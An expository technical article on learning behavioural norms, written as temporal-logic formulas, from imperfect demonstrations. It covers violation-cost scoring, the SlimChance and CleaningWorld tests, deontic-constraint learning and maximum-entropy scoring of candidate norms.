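# Inferring norms from demonstrations that are not optimal

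## Norms, demonstrations and what counts as recovering a norm

Norm inference is the task of watching an agent act and working out which rule it is trying to follow. A norm is a rule about what an agent must, may or must not do. Researchers usually write norms as formulas in temporal logic, which can express rules such as "never walk on the lawn" or "once the patient has refused care, give none until the patient asks for it again". The observed agent is called the demonstrator, and the system that infers the norm is called the learner. Much of the interest comes from robotics, where engineers cannot list in advance every rule a robot will need among people and would like it to learn some of them from how people behave.

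Inferring a norm from demonstrations requires an assumption about how the norm affects the demonstrator's behaviour. Most methods assume that the demonstrator acts optimally or makes only random errors. Real demonstrators can also be unlucky, careless or misinformed, or have conflicting goals. A learner that makes the wrong assumption can mistake errors for norms and vice versa.

Suppose a walker goes home through a park every morning and takes 12 steps around the lawn, although crossing it would take 8. Three explanations predict this same route. The walker may be obeying a norm against walking on the grass, may dislike wet shoes enough to take four extra steps to avoid wet grass, or may mistakenly believe that the way round is shorter.

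### States, policies and rewards

*Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) sets the problem in a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of an agent acting in an uncertain world. An MDP has a finite set of states $S$, a finite set of actions $A$, a starting state, and a transition function $P(s,a,s')$ that gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. It also has a reward function $R(s,a,s')$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ ($0 \le \gamma < 1$), which makes later rewards count for less. The agent tries to maximise the discounted sum $\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$. In the park, the state is the walker's position, the actions are steps in the four compass directions, and a reward of −1 per step would represent a wish to get home quickly.

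A policy $\pi(s,a)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, a condition known as the Markov property. An agent with such a reward therefore gains nothing by remembering how it reached the current state, and at least one of its best policies depends only on that state.

A demonstration, or trajectory, is a recorded sequence of states and actions. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes a set of demonstrations and an MDP without its reward function, and searches for a reward under which the observed behaviour would be optimal or nearly optimal. This reward is never unique. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. Every IRL algorithm therefore needs another principle for choosing among the candidate rewards.

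Early IRL research took demonstrators to be optimal, as *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) recounts. The usual way to relax this is Boltzmann rationality, a model in which better choices are exponentially more likely but never certain. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give the general form. When each option corresponds to one trajectory, the probability that a person with reward function $r$ picks option $c$ from a set $C$ is

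$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

The parameter $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is uniformly random, and as $\beta$ goes to infinity the probability of choosing anything but the best options goes to zero. If the walker cares only about distance, the two routes have rewards of −8 and −12. The walker then takes the longer route about 1.8% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and about 40% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$. What a learner concludes from seeing the detour therefore depends heavily on the value of $\beta$, which it may have to guess.

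A common variant applies the formula to single actions by replacing $r(c)$ with $Q^*(s,a)$, the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally from then on. The model is still widely used. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which is about learning from people's comparisons of AI outputs, calls it the standard model of human decision-making.

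### Norms as formulas about time

Norm inference replaces the unknown reward with an unknown formula. Kasenberg and colleagues define it as taking an MDP (with or without its reward) and a set of trajectories, and finding a statement $\varphi$ in a given logical language such that the trajectories approximate the behaviour of an agent attempting to satisfy $\varphi$. This definition allows for imperfect demonstrators because it doesn't require the attempt to succeed, but the learner then needs a measure of how close the attempt came. Kasenberg and Scheutz use a violation cost, roughly the number of time steps that one must leave out of a trajectory for the rest to satisfy the formula.

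The norms are written in linear temporal logic (LTL). An LTL formula combines simple propositions ("on the lawn", "at home") using the connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), and four operators for time.

| Operator | Meaning | An everyday rule | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | now and at every later step | Never walk on the lawn | G ¬onLawn |
| F | now or at some later step | Get home sooner or later | F atHome |
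| X | at the next step | If you are leaving, have the door locked at the next step | leaving → X doorLocked |
| U | one thing holds until another does, and the other does come | Do not eat until you have washed your hands | ¬eating U handsWashed |

Linear temporal logic (LTL) has no symbol for "ought". A formula describes a pattern of events, and it becomes a norm only when someone treats the pattern as binding. This format works well for obligations and prohibitions but badly for permissions, because a permission rules nothing out. A learner can at best notice that no prohibition seems to apply.

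An LTL formula is true or false of an infinite sequence of events, but every demonstration is finite. A finite record can refute "never walk on the lawn" but cannot establish it. It can establish "get home sooner or later", since one arrival is enough, but cannot refute it, since the agent might still get home after the record ends.

Many such formulas depend on the past. Whether a person at the table may eat depends on whether they have washed their hands, and the scene at the table may look the same either way. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, deal with this by the usual method of translating the formula into an automaton. This is a machine with a finite number of internal states that reads which propositions are true at each step and moves from one internal state to another accordingly. The hand-washing rule needs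 three: "not yet washed", "washed" and "rule broken". (The type in question, a deterministic Rabin automaton, accepts an infinite sequence if certain internal states keep recurring and certain others eventually stop.)

The learner then runs the automaton alongside the world. Each state of the combined model, called the product MDP, is a pair $(s,q)$ of a world state and an automaton state. When the world moves to $s'$, the automaton reads the propositions true in $s'$ and updates $q$, which adds just as much memory as the rule requires. Sitting at the table unwashed and sitting there washed are now different states, so a policy can treat them differently while still depending only on the current state.

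### The consent experiment

Why use a logic at all, when IRL already turns behaviour into an objective? Kasenberg and colleagues answer with a care robot. A patient signals from time to time that care is welcome or unwelcome, and is silent in between. The robot should give care if and only if the latest signal was consent, which in LTL is

$$\mathsf{G}\big((\text{consentGiven} \to (\mathsf{X}\,\text{careGiven})\ \mathsf{U}\ \text{consentWithdrawn}) \wedge (\text{consentWithdrawn} \to (\neg\mathsf{X}\,\text{careGiven})\ \mathsf{U}\ \text{consentGiven})\big)$$

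In their simulation, each of the two signals arrives with probability 0.1 at every step, never both together. The state records which signal, if any, is arriving and whether the robot gave care at the previous step, which makes six states. It does not record the patient's standing wish. In each of 500 trials, a planner that followed the norm produced 30 demonstrations of 30 steps. A standard IRL algorithm inferred a reward from them, and the resulting policy then ran for another 30 trajectories of the same length. In every trial, this policy gave care without consent or withheld care that the patient wanted at 30% to 70% of steps, roughly the error rate of choosing actions at random.

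Their explanation is that IRL yields policies without memory and that the task requires memory, but in this set-up the state already includes the robot's own last action. A robot that obeys each signal as it comes and otherwise repeats its last action would follow the norm from the first signal onwards, using only the six states. The obstacle was that the inferred reward attached one number to each state. The signals arrive at random, so the robot's choice affects only the record of whether it gave care. If giving care leads to a better future from one state, it does so from all of them. The best policy for any such reward is therefore to give care always or never (or the robot is indifferent), and either habit is wrong about half the time. A reward that depended on the action as well as the state could have produced the right behaviour.

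An earlier example shows more clearly why memory is needed. *Value Alignment or Misalignment* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) describes an agent that moves between two outer states through a middle one. Two norms together require it to keep going in the direction it was travelling. The middle state is the same in both directions, so a policy based only on the current state cannot obey both norms. An agent that tosses a fair coin in the middle fails half the time, and one that always makes the same choice there does no better. Here no reward over states and actions singles out the required behaviour.

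One objection is that the designer can add the missing information to the state. With a variable for the patient's last signal, the care robot's problem becomes an ordinary one for IRL. Kasenberg and colleagues accept this, but reply that the designer would have to know in advance which part of the past matters to a norm that nobody has yet learned, which is very nearly knowing the norm itself. Storing the whole past instead would prevent the agent from generalising from one occasion to another, because it would never be in the same state twice. The alternative is a mechanism that works out which memory to add while it learns. They point out that norm inference does this, since each candidate formula comes with its own automaton, but they concede that other mechanisms could do the same for rewards.

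Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, present an algorithm that infers a reward machine, which is an automaton that outputs rewards as it moves between internal states. If an agent behaves differently in the same place after two different histories, those histories must have led to different internal states. The algorithm collects all such pairs and searches for the smallest machine consistent with them. In a 4×4 grid where a robot patrols four rooms in a fixed order, histories of up to six steps were enough to recover the true machine, apart from the names of its internal states.

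Norm inference and the patrol experiment both require someone to supply the right propositions. Kasenberg and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and say IRL shares it, because IRL usually needs hand-picked features. A follow-up, *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026), removes this dependence by learning the propositions together with the machine. However, both this method and its predecessor take as input the exact policy of an agent that is optimal by a known standard. A handful of flawed demonstrations provides much less information, and the 2026 paper leaves robustness to limited data as an open question.

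The argument from memory counts against standard IRL, but not against rewards in general. The better reason to prefer a logic is that people can read the result. A parent, a nurse or a regulator can look at "G ¬onLawn" and say that it is wrong, which is hard to do with a table of numbers. The consent experiment did not show norm inference succeeding where IRL failed. Kasenberg and colleagues argue that their method could find the consent norm in principle, but they expect the search to take a long time because the formula is so complex.

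### Four ways of not being optimal

Whether a demonstration is optimal depends on the standard. The walker's detour is 50% longer than necessary, but it fully complies with the norm against walking on the grass. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (2026) notes in its survey of related work that some methods for learning LTL formulas assume this kind of demonstrator, who satisfies the formula but takes a longer path than necessary. Four departures from optimality need separating because they affect the evidence differently.

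A demonstrator can follow a sound policy and still get poor outcomes through bad luck. Kasenberg and Scheutz built a two-state world called SlimChance in which trying to reach the good state works 1% of the time and not trying never works. Their demonstrator aimed to be in the good state always and tried at every step, but it got there only once across three demonstrations of ten steps each. A learner that looks only at the states visited will see an agent that almost never does what it is supposed to do, whereas a learner that also looks at the actions will see that the agent kept trying.

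Random slips are errors in choosing an action that have no consistent direction. For example, the walker gets distracted and takes the wrong path one morning but not the next. Boltzmann rationality describes these errors, and more data helps with them. If the walker cares only about distance and $\beta$ is 0.1, one detour has a probability of 40%, but ten in a row have a probability of about one in ten thousand.

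Systematic errors do not average out over repeated demonstrations. A walker who believes that the lawn is wider than it is will walk around it every morning. Each repetition makes a learner that accounts only for random errors more confident that the walker dislikes walking on grass or follows a rule against it, when the detour comes from a false belief about the lawn's width.

A demonstrator with mixed motives need not be making a mistake. Arnold and colleagues give the example of opening a fire hydrant to put out a fire, or to cool down children in a heat wave, while a drought order restricts water use. Someone who balances these aims perfectly will still fall short on at least one of them. A learner that looks for a single norm will interpret the compromise as a weak attempt to follow that norm.

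The four can occur together, and one demonstration rarely shows which applies. A single set of footprints across the lawn might come from a walker who has no norm against crossing it, one who follows the norm but was not paying attention, or one who follows it except when late for a train.

### Four things that "recovery" can mean

Claims that a method "recovers" a norm are hard to compare, because the word covers several achievements of very different difficulty.

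In the strictest sense, recovering a norm means returning the formula the demonstrator was following, or a logically equivalent one ("never on the lawn" and "not ever on the lawn" should count as the same answer). Kasenberg and Scheutz tested this with a simulated vacuum cleaner whose norm was to keep vacuuming until the room is clean. They ran their search 20 times with each of two scoring methods, and it never returned that formula. Every run returned two shorter formulas, which mean "the room is always clean" and "the room always gets clean sooner or later". They argue that these formulas, especially the shorter one, describe the robot better than the one it was given, because they are simpler and generate identical trajectories.

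Counting that as success changes the standard to matching behaviour in the setting at hand. Shehab and colleagues adopt this standard explicitly. They call two reward machines policy-equivalent if optimal agents equipped with them would act alike in the given MDP, and they prove recovery only up to that equivalence. One of their examples shows how much this can leave undetermined. A robot has to stack blocks in a certain order while avoiding one bad configuration. Once the task is over, it acts at random whether it succeeded or failed, so its later behaviour does not show which ending was the good one. The algorithm found more than 1,000 machines with up to four internal states that were consistent with what the robot did, although the robot was optimal and the learner knew its policy for histories of up to eight steps.

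Candidates that agree in one setting can differ in another, so the right behaviour in new settings is a harder test. On a dry day, the walker with a norm still goes round the lawn, while the walker who dislikes wet shoes goes straight across. The mistaken walker's route depends on the next misjudgement. In this last case, the right behaviour also depends on the learner's purpose, because a learner meant to predict the walker should copy the error, while one meant to help the walker get home should correct it and cross the grass.

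Recovery can also mean identifying the demonstrator's own aim, such as why the walker goes round. Arnold and colleagues object to IRL that a learner might observe the proper behaviour in every state and still know only what to do, not why. The objection also applies to formulas. Kasenberg and colleagues liken norm inference to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the strategy of predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. They do not claim to know what the demonstrator is actually thinking, and they also try the method on demonstrators that follow a reward and no norm at all.

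Even in a very simple scene, a demonstration can leave the aim ambiguous. Jeon and colleagues use a grid with a rug between the start and the goal, much like the lawn. A demonstrated path round the rug rules out rewards that favour stepping on it or getting it dirty, but is consistent with both a dislike of stepping on it and a dislike of dirtying it. The walker's twelve steps are ambiguous in the same way, and even after watching a hundred more mornings with the same wet grass, we could not distinguish the norm from a dislike of wet shoes.

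## Scoring a norm by how far behaviour departs from it

To compare candidate norms, the method that Kasenberg and Scheutz published in 2017 scores each formula by how far the demonstrator's behaviour departs from it, compared with how far random behaviour would. Checking only whether the behaviour satisfied the formula would not distinguish an agent that almost always keeps a rule from one that never does, since both fail the check. The method works well when the demonstrator is unlucky but badly when the demonstrator makes mistakes, because of one step in the calculation.

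### Violation cost

Take an infinite trajectory $\tau$ and choose a set $N$ of time steps to leave out, and let $\tau\backslash N$ be what remains. The violation cost of $\tau$ for a formula $\varphi$ is

$$\mathrm{Viol}_\varphi(\tau) = \min_{N:\ \tau\backslash N \,\models\, \varphi}\ \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbf{1}_{t\in N}$$

The symbol $\models$ means "satisfies", and $\mathbf{1}_{t\in N}$ equals 1 if step $t$ is deleted and 0 otherwise. The cost is the smallest discounted number of steps that one must delete for the rest to satisfy the formula. A trajectory that already satisfies the formula has a cost of 0.

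Suppose the walker from the previous section is on the lawn at steps 3, 4 and 5. The walk satisfies "never walk on the lawn" only if those three steps are removed. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the cost of removing them is $0.9^3 + 0.9^4 + 0.9^5$, or about 1.98.

The minimum matters when there are several ways to repair a violation. For example, a rule might require anyone who is leaving to have the door locked at the next step. If someone leaves and the door stays unlocked for two steps, deleting either the moment of leaving or the two unlocked steps repairs the violation. The formula uses the option that deletes fewer steps, which here is deleting the moment of leaving.

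This measure scores a violation by how long it lasts, and Kasenberg and colleagues explicitly assume that longer violations are worse. A theft that takes one step therefore counts as less severe than a walk of several steps across forbidden grass. The discount, which keeps the sum finite, also gives early violations more weight than late ones, though there is no moral reason for this.

### The cost of a policy

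The learner also needs the expected cost of a policy, which it gets from the product MDP described earlier, in which each state pairs a world state $s$ with an automaton state $q$. Kasenberg and Scheutz add one choice. At each step the automaton either reads the new world state as usual or skips it, and skipping costs 1. The expected cost of a policy $\pi$ then satisfies

$$\mathrm{Viol}(s,q) = \sum_{a} \pi((s,q),a) \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\, \min\{\,1+\gamma\,\mathrm{Viol}(s',q),\ \ \gamma\,\mathrm{Viol}(s',q')\,\}$$

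Here $q'$ is the automaton state that follows $q$ when the automaton reads the propositions true in $s'$. The first option in the braces skips the step and leaves $q$ unchanged. The second reads the step and adds no penalty, but may move the automaton to a state from which later penalties are high. The learner applies this equation repeatedly until the values converge.

If the formula can no longer come true from some state, the algorithm also sets the cost of that state to $1/(1-\gamma)$, the cost of skipping every step for ever. Without this rule, skipping nothing and letting the formula fail would always have the lowest cost, and every policy would have a cost of zero.

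The policy may depend on both $s$ and $q$, so when the learner tests a candidate norm, it assumes that the demonstrator knew that norm and kept track of it. Kasenberg and Scheutz make this assumption because the learner could not otherwise detect complex patterns over time.

### Subtracting random behaviour

A low cost doesn't show that the demonstrator was trying to follow the norm, since the formula G ⊤ ("always true") has a cost of zero whatever anyone does. The method therefore subtracts the cost for an agent that chooses uniformly at random among the actions available in each state. Lower scores are better, and a score of zero, which G ⊤ always gets, means that the observed behaviour fits the formula no better than random behaviour does.

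The baseline also limits how well a norm can score. A cost cannot fall below zero, so a norm's gain over random behaviour can be no larger than the cost of random behaviour itself. If a random walker would hardly ever reach the pond at the far end of a park, a norm against stepping into it would score close to zero even if the demonstrator kept it perfectly for years. The method is good at finding norms that take effort to follow, but it can barely detect prohibitions on things that rarely happen anyway.

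### What happened and what the agent could expect

Kasenberg and Scheutz offer two versions of the score. The state-based version uses only the states that the demonstrator visited. For each demonstration, the learner uses dynamic programming to find the choice of steps to skip that has the lowest penalty. It works forward one step at a time, keeping the lowest-penalty way to reach each automaton state.

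The record is finite but the cost covers an infinite future, so the learner has to assume something about what happens afterwards. It assumes that the demonstrator acts at random once the record ends. The authors concede that this is probably false, but assuming continued effort would lower the cost artificially. For $m$ demonstrations $\tau^1,\dots,\tau^m$ the score is

$$\mathrm{Obj}^S(\varphi) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathrm{Viol}^S_\varphi(\tau^i) \;-\; m\,\mathrm{Viol}_\varphi(\pi_{\text{rand}})$$

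where $\mathrm{Viol}^S_\varphi$ is the cost of the recorded steps plus the expected cost of the random future.

The action-based version asks what the demonstrator could expect from its actions. It uses the same cheapest reading to work out which product state the demonstrator was in at each step, and then collects the set $A^*(s,q)$ of all actions that the demonstrator took in that state. From these sets it builds a policy $\pi_{A^*}$, which picks uniformly at random among the actions in $A^*(s,q)$. In states that the demonstrator never visited, it picks among all available actions. The score is

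$$\mathrm{Obj}^A(\varphi) = \mathrm{Viol}_\varphi(\pi_{A^*}) - \mathrm{Viol}_\varphi(\pi_{\text{rand}})$$

The recorded outcomes now matter only because they determine which states the learner sees. A norm's score depends on the world's true transition probabilities, so the method also assumes that the demonstrator knew them.

### Searching for formulas

Fit alone would favour long formulas tailored to the data, so the method also minimises the number of symbols in the formula ("G good" has two). The learner looks for Pareto-efficient formulas, those for which it has found no other formula that is at least as good on both objectives and better on one. The result is a set of formulas that balance simplicity and fit differently.

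The number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their length, so there are far too many to try them all. Kasenberg and Scheutz instead use genetic programming, a search method modelled on natural selection. They represent each formula as a tree of symbols. Each run maintains a population of 100 formulas over 50 generations and produces new ones by swapping branches between trees or changing parts of them at random. They ran the search 20 times for each score in each test world and considered only formulas that begin with G, which means "always".

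The method has no rule for choosing a formula from the resulting set and leaves the choice to system designers, who may differ in how much they value simplicity. Kasenberg (2018), in *Learning and Obeying Conflicting Norms in Stochastic Domains*, adds that only one formula from the set should be chosen, and leaves learning several weighted norms together to future work.

### SlimChance: telling bad luck from indifference

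SlimChance is the two-state world from the previous section, in which trying to reach the good state works 1% of the time. The demonstrator, whose norm was G good, chose "try" rather than "notry" at all 30 steps and reached the good state once.

With the state-based score, the search returned the true norm in only 2 of 20 runs. In the other 18, it returned G ⊥ ("always false"), a norm that no behaviour could satisfy. The two formulas are equally short, and their published scores are identical to seven decimal places (−0.3139852), so neither objective favoured the true norm.

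The definitions don't explain this tie. Nothing can satisfy "always false", so observed and random behaviour should both incur the maximum cost, and the score should be zero. If the discount factor is 0.99, the true norm should score about −0.85, because the demonstrator reached the good state once and random behaviour would reach it only 0.15 times on average in 30 steps. Both scores are calculations from the published formulas, and the paper doesn't comment on the gap.

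The same calculation does support the concern about luck. An agent that tries 30 times has a 74% chance of never reaching the good state. If it never does, the true norm scores about +0.14, which is worse than random behaviour, and "always false" wins with a score of zero. Under the state-based score, finding the right norm in this world therefore depends mostly on the demonstrator's luck.

The action-based score returned the true norm in all 20 runs. The demonstrator always chose "try", which on average produces twice as many good steps as acting at random. This comparison holds even though good steps hardly ever occurred.

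Some runs also returned longer formulas that fit better. The five-symbol formula G(good ∨ X good), "at every step, it is good now or will be at the next step", scored −0.940, compared with −0.462 for the true norm. This is probably because the weaker rule allows a bad step if a good one follows it, so each visit to the good state saves two steps from deletion and the advantage over random behaviour doubles. The true norm stayed in the set only because it is shorter. A designer who considered only fit would have picked the wrong formula, even though the demonstrator made no mistakes.

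### What a single slip does

The action-based score handles bad luck by ignoring outcomes, but it has no comparable way to handle mistakes. The set $A^*$ records whether the demonstrator ever took an action in a state, but not how often, so an action taken once by accident gets the same probability as one taken a thousand times on purpose.

SlimChance shows how much this matters. Suppose the demonstrations are as before, except that the demonstrator once chose "notry" in the bad state. Kasenberg and Scheutz did not test this case, so the figures below are calculated from their definitions.

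Without the slip, the inferred policy always tries and is in the good state 1% of the time. Random behaviour tries half the time and is in the good state 0.5% of the time. The inferred policy's advantage over random behaviour is therefore 0.005 per step.

With the slip, the inferred policy tries only half the time in the bad state. It still always tries in the good state, where the learner saw no other action. If $g$ is the long-run share of time in the good state, then

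$$g = 0.005\,(1-g) + 0.01\,g, \qquad\text{so}\qquad g = \frac{0.005}{0.995} \approx 0.005025$$

One wrong action out of 30 cuts the advantage over random behaviour to about 0.000025 per step, roughly 200 times less than before. With a discount factor of 0.99, the true norm's score goes from about −0.5 to about −0.0025. That is still slightly better than the score of "always false", which should be zero, but almost all the evidence that the demonstrator was trying to follow the norm is gone.

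More data would make this worse, because random slips accumulate here, although they should be the easiest kind of error to average out. If the demonstrator slips once in a hundred steps, a record of 30 steps has a 26% chance of containing at least one slip, and a record of 300 steps has a 95% chance. Under Boltzmann rationality every action has some chance of being chosen, so a long enough record will contain every action in every state that the demonstrator keeps returning to. Once this happens in every state that matters, $\pi_{A^*}$ is the random policy and every formula scores zero.

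The obvious repair is to count how often the demonstrator chose each action. In the example, it chose "try" on 28 of its 29 visits to the bad state. A policy that copied this frequency would keep about 93% of the original advantage. The likelihood models in the next section allow for such occasional failures from the start.

Slips affect the state-based score much less. Replacing one failed "try" with "notry" would change none of the states in the SlimChance record, so the score would stay the same. In the park, walking on the grass one morning in a hundred would add about 2 to the total over a hundred demonstrations. Under the action-based score, the same lapse would lead the learner to treat the walker as someone who decides by coin toss every morning whether to walk on the grass.

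The two scores therefore suit different settings. The state-based score is safer when actions reliably have their intended effect, as in the park, because luck doesn't affect the outcome. The exception is a slip with lasting consequences, such as letting a robot's battery run flat, because every bad step that follows counts against the demonstrator. Neither score is adequate when the world is random and the demonstrator is also careless.

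A recent method, *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, allows for errors in the recordings instead. It assumes that up to $k$ entries in each recording may be wrong, where an entry is the truth or falsehood of one proposition at one step. It looks for the shortest formula that fits at least one possible correction of each recording, although it can let a set fraction of the recordings fail. The method is intended for faulty sensors and lost data. It could also handle a demonstrator's slips, but a walker who spends three steps on the grass needs three corrections, and every other recording would then be allowed three as well. The user must also know $k$ in advance and must normally supply examples of behaviour to avoid, which are not available to someone who only watches a demonstrator.

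### CleaningWorld: losing the true norm without any mistakes

The second test world contains the robot from the previous section whose norm was to keep vacuuming until the room is clean. The room starts with five units of dirt and the robot with a battery level of three, and vacuuming reduces both by one. The robot can also dock, wait while it charges, and undock.

The battery makes the norm impossible to keep. A planner that minimised violation cost vacuumed at only four of the ten recorded steps. It spent the other six docking, charging and undocking, and left one unit of dirt at the end. The world is deterministic, so all three demonstrations were identical.

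| Formula | Meaning | Symbols | State-based score | Action-based score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G roomClean | The room is always clean | 2 | −208.70 | −72.74 |
| G F roomClean | The room always gets clean sooner or later | 3 | −216.91 | −75.16 |
| G((X vacuum) U roomClean) | Keep vacuuming until the room is clean (the true norm) | 5 | −215.79 | −75.11 |

The search generated the true norm but discarded it because "sooner or later" is shorter and fits slightly better on both scores, by about 0.5% and 0.07%. The true norm's extra detail probably counted against it, since the robot had to stop vacuuming to recharge, and "sooner or later" allows for that.

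The scores also depend heavily on what the method assumes happens after the record ends. The room is not clean in any recorded state, so "the room is always clean" fails in all of them. Its good state-based score must therefore come from the assumed future, in which a robot acting at random is more likely to finish cleaning when one unit of dirt is left than when five are.

Kasenberg and Scheutz defend the shorter formulas on the grounds that they lead to the same trajectories, but that need not be true in other worlds. In a flat where the owner sometimes sweeps, a robot that followed "sooner or later" could wait for the owner to do it, while one that followed the original norm would start vacuuming. Repeating the demonstration would not have helped, because the same robot would have done the same thing again in the same room. There is therefore a limit to what better models of human error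 can achieve, since in CleaningWorld the learner returned a different norm even though the demonstrator was optimal by the method's own standard.

### Running time

| World | States | Actions | State-based score | Action-based score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlimChance | 2 | 2 | about 3 minutes | about 6 minutes |
| CleaningWorld | 77 | 5 | about 5 hours 19 minutes | about 9 hours 9 minutes |

These are average times. Each round of the cost calculation takes time proportional to the square of the number of world states, multiplied by the number of automaton states and the number of actions. The learner repeats the whole calculation for every candidate formula. The authors call the approach "certainly intractable" for much larger problems. They also concede that IRL would easily find suitable rewards in both test worlds, probably faster.

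Searching for formulas has become much faster since then. The survey *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (2025) describes a method by Valizadeh and colleagues that evaluates formulas in parallel on graphics processors, and calls it perhaps the most scalable method. However, this method looks for a formula consistent with a given set of traces. A learner that uses violation cost must also solve a planning problem for each candidate formula to find out how random behaviour would fare, and checking traces faster does not remove that work.

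### Obligations and permissions from expert demonstrations

Scheutz and Little, in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, replace the search with a single pass through the demonstrations. They describe the earlier methods as feasible only in small domains. If the learner has seen only one action in a state, it treats that action as obligatory there. If it has seen several, it treats them all as permitted. It treats every action it has not seen as forbidden, unless it has explicit instructions or evidence to the contrary. In a second learning stage, it looks for the best way to do the task using only obligatory and permitted actions.

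The method was tested in a simulated supermarket where the agent had to find the shopping baskets. The demonstrator was an agent trained by trial and error, with penalties for breaking norms such as not bumping into walls, shelves or other shoppers. From 1,000 demonstrations, the learner assigned an obligatory action to 278 of the 349 states in which it had something to learn. With so few choices left, it completed the task almost every time from the start of training. An ordinary learner needed around 1,500 practice episodes to do as well.

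Most of these 278 obligations are not norms in any ordinary sense. A trained agent usually does the same thing whenever it is in the same place, so the rule counts its habits as obligations. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an "obligatory" action may be just the best one, and a "forbidden" one merely inefficient. Treating habits as obligations is a useful caution for their purpose, because it keeps the learner within behaviour it has seen.

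They explicitly state the same assumption about mistakes that the 2017 method makes. Demonstrators may be inefficient, for example by taking a long route to the baskets, but they must conform to the norms. The learner doesn't count how often it sees an action, so after a single violation it treats the action as permitted, and no amount of later good behaviour changes that.

A slip in the demonstrations can have worse consequences here than in the 2017 method, where it weakens the evidence for a norm. The second stage chooses the most rewarding permitted action, and breaking a norm is often a shortcut. Suppose the learner watches the walker go round the lawn on 99 mornings and across it once. Both directions are then permitted at the edge of the grass. If the learner's reward favours getting home quickly, it will take the 8-step route across the lawn every day instead of the 12-step route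 around it. Scheutz and Little point out that their learner can outperform all its demonstrators by combining the best parts of their routes, but the same ability lets it adopt one person's lapse as its regular behaviour.

The method also no longer tolerates bad luck, since it assumes that every action succeeds. If the learner ends up by chance in a state that no demonstrator visited, it classifies the state as forbidden and has no guidance on how to leave. Scheutz and Little call this the main limitation of their approach.

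They also extract broader obligations by comparing places that all the demonstrations have in common. From two shopping trips with no violations, the learner concluded that a shopper must at some point get a basket, put something in it, pay and leave. These are recognisable shopping norms, but two trips are very little evidence. One list led to chicken first and the other to lettuce, so the learner inferred only that the basket must not stay empty. If both had led to chicken first, the same procedure would presumably have made buying chicken an obligation.

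## Treating mistakes as random noise

The action-based score can fail after a single slip because it ignores how often the demonstrator does something. In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017) compare how often the demonstrations satisfy a candidate norm with how often random behaviour would. A demonstration that violates the norm then lowers its score without ruling it out.

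### Deriving the score

Their method treats a norm $\varphi$ as a yes-or-no test on a whole run of fixed length, such as 20 steps. A run with one step on the lawn and a run with ten both fail "never walk on the lawn", although violation cost would distinguish them.

Let $q$ be the probability that an agent choosing its actions at random satisfies $\varphi$, and let $p$ be the probability that the demonstrator does. Many distributions over runs have a success rate of $p$. The principle of maximum entropy is to choose the most spread-out of these, because it assumes nothing beyond the success rate. That distribution has the form

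$$P(\xi \mid \varphi) = P_{\text{rand}}(\xi)\,\frac{e^{\lambda \varphi(\xi)}}{Z}$$

Here $P_{\text{rand}}(\xi)$ is the probability of the run $\xi$ under random behaviour, $\varphi(\xi)$ is 1 if the run satisfies the norm and 0 if not, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since $\varphi(\xi)$ has only two values, the formula multiplies the probability of every successful run by one factor and that of every failed run by another. Successful runs have a total probability of $q$ under random behaviour and must have a total of $p$ here, so their factor is $p/q$. The same reasoning gives the factor for failed runs:

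$$P(\xi \mid \varphi) = P_{\text{rand}}(\xi) \times \begin{cases} p/q & \text{if } \xi \text{ satisfies } \varphi \\ (1-p)/(1-q) & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

Suppose there are $n$ independent demonstrations and $k$ of them succeed. Multiplying their probabilities and taking logarithms gives

$$\ln P(X \mid \varphi) = \text{constant} + k \ln\frac{p}{q} + (n-k)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

The constant is the same for every norm. The learner doesn't know $p$, so it uses the observed rate $k/n$, and the score becomes

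$$n\,D(p\,\|\,q), \qquad D(p\,\|\,q) = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two rates, measured in nats. It is zero when the demonstrator does no better than chance and grows as the rates move apart. If two norms differ by one nat, the demonstrations are about 2.7 times as likely under the better one.

This score handles an isolated slip well. Suppose a random walker would stay off the lawn half the time. The norm against walking on the grass then scores 69.3 nats after a hundred mornings without a lapse, and 63.7 if there is a lapse on one of those mornings.

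### Ten demonstrations and two norms

A norm that the demonstrator sometimes breaks can beat one that the demonstrator always keeps. Suppose a learner has ten demonstrations and two candidates.

| Norm | Demonstrations that satisfy it | Random runs that satisfy it | Nats per demonstration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 10 | 30% | 0.534 | 5.34 |
| B | 10 of 10 | 60% | 0.511 | 5.11 |
| B, if it is slightly harder to keep by chance | 10 of 10 | 55% | 0.598 | 5.98 |

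Each success adds 0.98 nats to the score of norm A, because random behaviour seldom satisfies it, and each of the two failures subtracts 1.25. Norm B gains only 0.51 per success. The demonstrations are therefore about 1.3 times as likely under A as under B. If random behaviour satisfies B 55% of the time instead of 60%, they are 1.9 times as likely under B as under A.

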